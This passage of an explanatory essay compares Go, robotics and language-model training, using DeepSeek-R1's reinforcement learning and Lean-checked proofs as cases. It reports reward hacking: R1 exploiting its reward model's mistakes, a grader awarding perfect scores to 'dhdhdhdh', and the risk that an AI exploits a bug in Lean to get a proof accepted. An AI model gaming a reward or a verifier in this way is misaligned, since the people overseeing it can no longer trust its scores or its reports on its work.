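A similar problem occurs in factories. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) tested a robot on moving 30 bags from a bin into boxes, with a minute for each bag. Common failures included grasping several bags at once and leaving a bag partly outside the box. Sometimes the robot tried to recover and failed again. Physical Intelligence quotes a customer who praises π0.6 for higher throughput in packing orders and for "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", so people were still intervening there too.

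The best laundry result comes from a much narrower job, folding towels. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a robot from the French startup Gobano Robotics ran for 18 hours in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a person's speed. It detected and corrected its own mistakes, but the towels were all white and the robot did nothing else. A home robot called Neo will attempt a wider range of chores, but a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely.

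In Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote that no robot could yet reliably do the whole laundry, from sorting the clothes to ironing them. But a humanoid had just run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Fung pointed out that the track is predictable and the finish line doesn't change shape. In Karpathy's terms, sprinting is closer to Go than laundry is, although it looks more impressive.

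Investors expect more, and Physical Intelligence was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion in October 2026 (Dina 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). But the company itself said that real-world applications "are not easy".

### Better simulators or continual learning?

Researchers disagree about what would make robots more reliable. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to follow language models, with large-scale imitation and then reinforcement learning in simulation. He notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which trained partly on first-person video and recordings of remotely controlled robots, can already control robots on basic tasks without further training. But he thinks imitation will leave robots unreliable, and that people cannot correct them by hand on every new task. He proposes building conventional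 simulators from real scenes, letting robots practise in them, and then using the improved policy on real robots.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, distrusts simulators. He called the world infinitely complex and any simulation of it "microscopic" in remarks quoted in The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…*. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed call this the big world hypothesis. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the hypothesis is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

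If Vedder is right, Karpathy identified a real but temporary obstacle. Robots would become reliable once engineers built simulators good enough to replace Go's rules, as the weak reading predicts. If Sutton is right, AlphaGo's way of practising will never be enough for robots in the open world, however good simulators become, but reinforcement learning could still succeed by other means. An agent that learned household work from ordinary experience, without a simulator or people to score it, would seriously challenge the weak reading, though it might still depend on a learned model of the world, which would count as a replacement for Go's rules.

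Sutton's argument proves less than it may seem to, because a simulator only has to contain enough of the world to train a policy that works on the task. MuZero's model leaves out most of what is on the screen, and domain randomisation makes some simulation errors harmless. His objection is more convincing for homes, where cloth, children and pets are hard to simulate and keep changing.

Vedder is more confident than the evidence on laundry supports. π*0.6 improved by practicing with real clothes, which is closer to what Sutton recommends, although it learned in batches rather than continually. Button-up shirts would be a good test of Vedder's approach, since they were hard for π*0.6 and their cloth is difficult to simulate.

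## Do large language models fit the essay's argument or break it?

Large language models mostly fit Karpathy's argument. Trial and error improves them most in mathematics and coding, where a computer can run and score millions of attempts. They handle a far broader range of tasks than any game program, but AlphaGo's method cannot explain that breadth, which came mainly from human text.

### Two stages of training

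A language model is a neural network that is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. AlphaGo's training also began with imitation, but only of Go players.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. In a review of 2025 quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), Karpathy wrote that training with verifiable rewards had become the "de facto new major stage" that year. An automatic check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, computes these rewards.

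*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek's first model, R1-Zero, went straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to imitate in between. To set the reward, a program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran its code for coding problems on prepared tests. The model also earned an equally weighted formatting reward for separating its reasoning from its answer.

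The model writes several answers to each question, and the training procedure gives each answer i a weight, called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the formatting reward, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

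A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its weight would be +2.65. But if all eight were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question.

The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is

J = average over i of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. If a correct answer becomes 10% more probable, its term rises from 1.73 to about 1.9. The clip removes the benefit of raising that probability beyond a set limit, and βD penalizes moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

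The group average replaces the value function that AlphaGo and the laundry-folding robot π*0.6 used. DeepSeek left out the value function because it would have been about as large as the model, and because it is hard to predict from a partial answer whether the full answer will be right.

In the real run, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's score. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began checking its work and trying other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

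R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples and further rounds of training to produce R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME and did better than 96.3% of contestants on the programming site Codeforces.

### Why tree search did not help

R1 does not use tree search, although Guo and colleagues tried it. They had the model divide its answers into steps, used a value function to guide a Monte Carlo tree search through them, and trained both the model and the value function on the results. They hoped to repeat this cycle, as AlphaGo Zero had done.

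Guo and colleagues ran into two problems with search. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, so they limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, and it got stuck on mediocre answers. They also couldn't train a value function that judged partial answers well enough to keep improving the model. They add that their failure doesn't prove the approach impossible. Search did help while the model was answering questions, when they paired it with an already trained value function.

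Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, gives a more specific reason in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*. AlphaGo's search gives a bonus to moves it has rarely tried, so it has to count how often it has tried each one. A language model will almost never produce the same line of reasoning twice, so nearly every count stays at zero or one and the bonus is no longer useful for guiding the search.

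Learning is much less efficient without the search. AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network an improved target for every move, even in a game it lost. Training a language model applies a single weight to all the tokens in an answer, and answers can be long. R1's averaged 8,793 tokens on a set of mathematics competitions from 2024.

Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. If a model tries three wrong approaches before reaching the right answer, training reinforces those approaches too.

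Jang illustrates the waste with two equally good Go policies that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 games because it happened to play a single better move in one of them. If training reinforces all the winner's moves, that useful example is mixed in with thousands from which there is nothing new to learn. Over millions of games, the useful moves begin to stand out, which is also why the method works for language models.

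The original AlphaGo's self-play stage had the same weakness, since it made all of the winner's moves more probable. R1's training is closer to that stage than to AlphaGo Zero's training. Jang thinks the "jury is still out" on search for language models, and expects search to suit mathematics better than a task like business negotiation.

### Which of Go's conditions hold?

Competition problems share most of Go's convenient conditions, but advising a company on a product launch shares few of them, even though it also consists largely of writing.

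| Condition | Competition mathematics and coding | Advising on a product launch |
|---|---|---|
| No chance | A check gives the same result each time | The same plan may succeed or fail |
| Nothing hidden | The problem states everything needed | Rivals keep their plans private |
| Separate moves | The model picks one token at a time | The same, while it writes the plan |
| Perfect simulator | A computer runs the code or checks the steps | Nobody can simulate the customers |
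| Short games | Most attempts take minutes | Results take months |
| Clear, cheap score | An answer key, tests or a proof checker | Sales have many causes besides the advice |
| Human examples | Textbooks, solutions and public code | Much general advice, few full records |

In November 2025 Karpathy reduced the list to three conditions. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, he wrote that a neural network can practise a task if the environment is "resettable", "efficient" and "rewardable". This means the network can start again, make many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. He expected AI to advance fastest on tasks like these, and more slowly on creative or strategic work and on tasks that need common sense.

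The shorter list no longer requires that a problem be free of chance and hidden information or have separate moves. This fits the record of game programs, which learned to manage without those three conditions but still needed a computer to run and score their practice. In 2017 Karpathy used Go's conditions to explain why AlphaGo's success would not carry over to most problems, but by 2025 he was using similar conditions to predict which jobs AI would take on next.

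DeepSeek's experience with software engineering shows that a clear score isn't enough if it is slow to obtain. A competition program can be tested almost instantly, but checking a change to a large piece of software takes much longer. Guo and colleagues therefore did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 improved only modestly on DeepSeek's earlier model in that area.

### How clear is the score in mathematics?

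A proof checker is about as close as mathematics comes to the rules of Go. An author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean, the best-known checker, verifies every step.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) calls this a longstanding problem in mathematical physics. Physicists use this type of theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills first wrote down in 1954, to describe the strong nuclear force. In under two years, AI had gone from school competitions to a famous research problem, in a field where a computer can check the answer.

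The proof also shows the limits of automatic scoring. A committee of five experts reviewed it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but the hard question is whether the theorem it proves is the one OpenAI announced. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on.

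Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For example, someone who wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might mistakenly write "some even number" in the formal statement. Lean would then accept a one-line proof, since 4 = 2 + 2. Go doesn't have this problem, because the only aim is to win the game.

The Yang–Mills proof was one of many. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% came with Lean code. Three of the papers without it have been retracted because of a sign error, which a proof checker is good at catching. But Lean recently had a bug that affected its reliability, and an AI system under pressure to get a proof accepted might exploit such a bug. The post concludes that Lean code written by AI is important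 evidence that a proof is correct, but only after further tests, which nobody has yet run systematically on OpenAI's papers.

These cases support O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, a reply to Karpathy that welcomes the focus on verifiability but warns that verification might be harder than training the models. That may well be true for a new theorem, since a committee of physicists had to work out what the Yang–Mills proof established.

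Training is an easier case. Once an expert has written a theorem's statement correctly, a program can try to prove it a million times with no further human help, whereas a robot's human helper may have to reset the scene after every attempt. Getting a good score in mathematics therefore takes human work mostly once per problem, which is much easier to manage than work on every attempt.

### Where the score is unclear

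There is no answer key for a good essay or useful advice, so DeepSeek used a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two replies is more helpful. To create the training examples, the team had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of replies four times and kept 66,000 pairs in which one reply was clearly better.

The replacement worked for a while. Guo and colleagues used it for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because with longer training the model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Karpathy gave Patel a more extreme example. In one training run, a language model that was grading mathematics answers suddenly began awarding perfect scores. The answers started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string the grading model had not been trained on and happened to rate as certainly correct. Engineers can train the grading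 model to reject that string, but the next round of training will probably produce another that gets a high score.

R1's final round of training raised its score from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests judged by GPT-4. Some of that gain may be specific to the test, because DeepSeek used ArenaHard's prompt format to create the reward model's training examples.

Karpathy blames this difference in rewards for the uneven abilities of language models. He returned to the subject in April 2026 at Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026*, an event for founders and researchers. He then posted an AI-written account of the talk, the *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, on his blog. Its title includes the phrase "jagged intelligence". *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a commentary on the talk, repeats an example in which models that are superb at code and mathematics can fail to see that you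 shouldn't walk to a car wash 50 metres away, presumably because you need to bring the car.

The pattern is real, but it doesn't by itself show that rewards are the cause. DeepSeek's pre-training text also contained a lot of mathematics and code, so its model might have been better at those subjects anyway. R1's development offers stronger evidence that reinforcement learning mainly improved what the reward measured. After one round that concentrated on reasoning, the model's AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, while its ArenaHard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

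The weak reading of Karpathy's argument predicts this result. But the result comes from a single early-2025 model, and practice on a wider range of tasks might carry over better.

### Where the breadth came from

Karpathy told Patel that the field, including OpenAI in its early work, had made "a bit of a misstep" by spending years training programs on games. He had wanted a program that does useful work in the real world, as an accountant does. At OpenAI he worked on one that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He said the project came far too early, because a program that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward. Developers now train similar programs successfully, but they start from a language model.

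Under the formula for the advantage, a model that gets every answer wrong learns nothing, so it must already solve some problems before practice can help. DeepSeek-V3-Base, after learning from text alone, scored 15.6% on the AIME. Guo and colleagues tried the same training on two much smaller models and found no meaningful improvement. A small model that specialised in mathematics did improve, to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version, so size isn't the whole explanation.

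Go programs avoid this difficulty through self-play. One side wins every game, even when both play at random, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from the start. Its opponent improved at the same rate, which kept the games at the right level. A mathematics problem doesn't get easier for a beginner, and a model that outputs random tokens would practically never solve one.

Imitation remained valuable even after DeepSeek had a strong model. The team trained one mid-sized model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on the AIME. Another copy, trained only to imitate 800,000 samples produced with R1, scored 72.6%. Those samples were not human text, but R1 had learned from human text before producing them. The web pages in its original training data also included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

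Richard Sutton, who doubts that simulators can prepare robots for the real world, is also less impressed by language models. According to Sequoia Capital, he says they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". In DeepSeek's copying experiment, however, training on a stronger model's output beat practice by a wide margin, which counts against their claim as a general rule. The experiment doesn't address their main complaint that models stop learning once their training ends.

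AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples because it had a simulator, a score and an opponent of its own strength. Predicting text requires none of these. The next word in the text is the correct answer, and people had already written trillions of words on every subject for their own purposes. Language models could therefore learn without the conditions Go provided, which AlphaGo had not shown how to do, and they gained a broad competence that no amount of practice at a board game would have produced.
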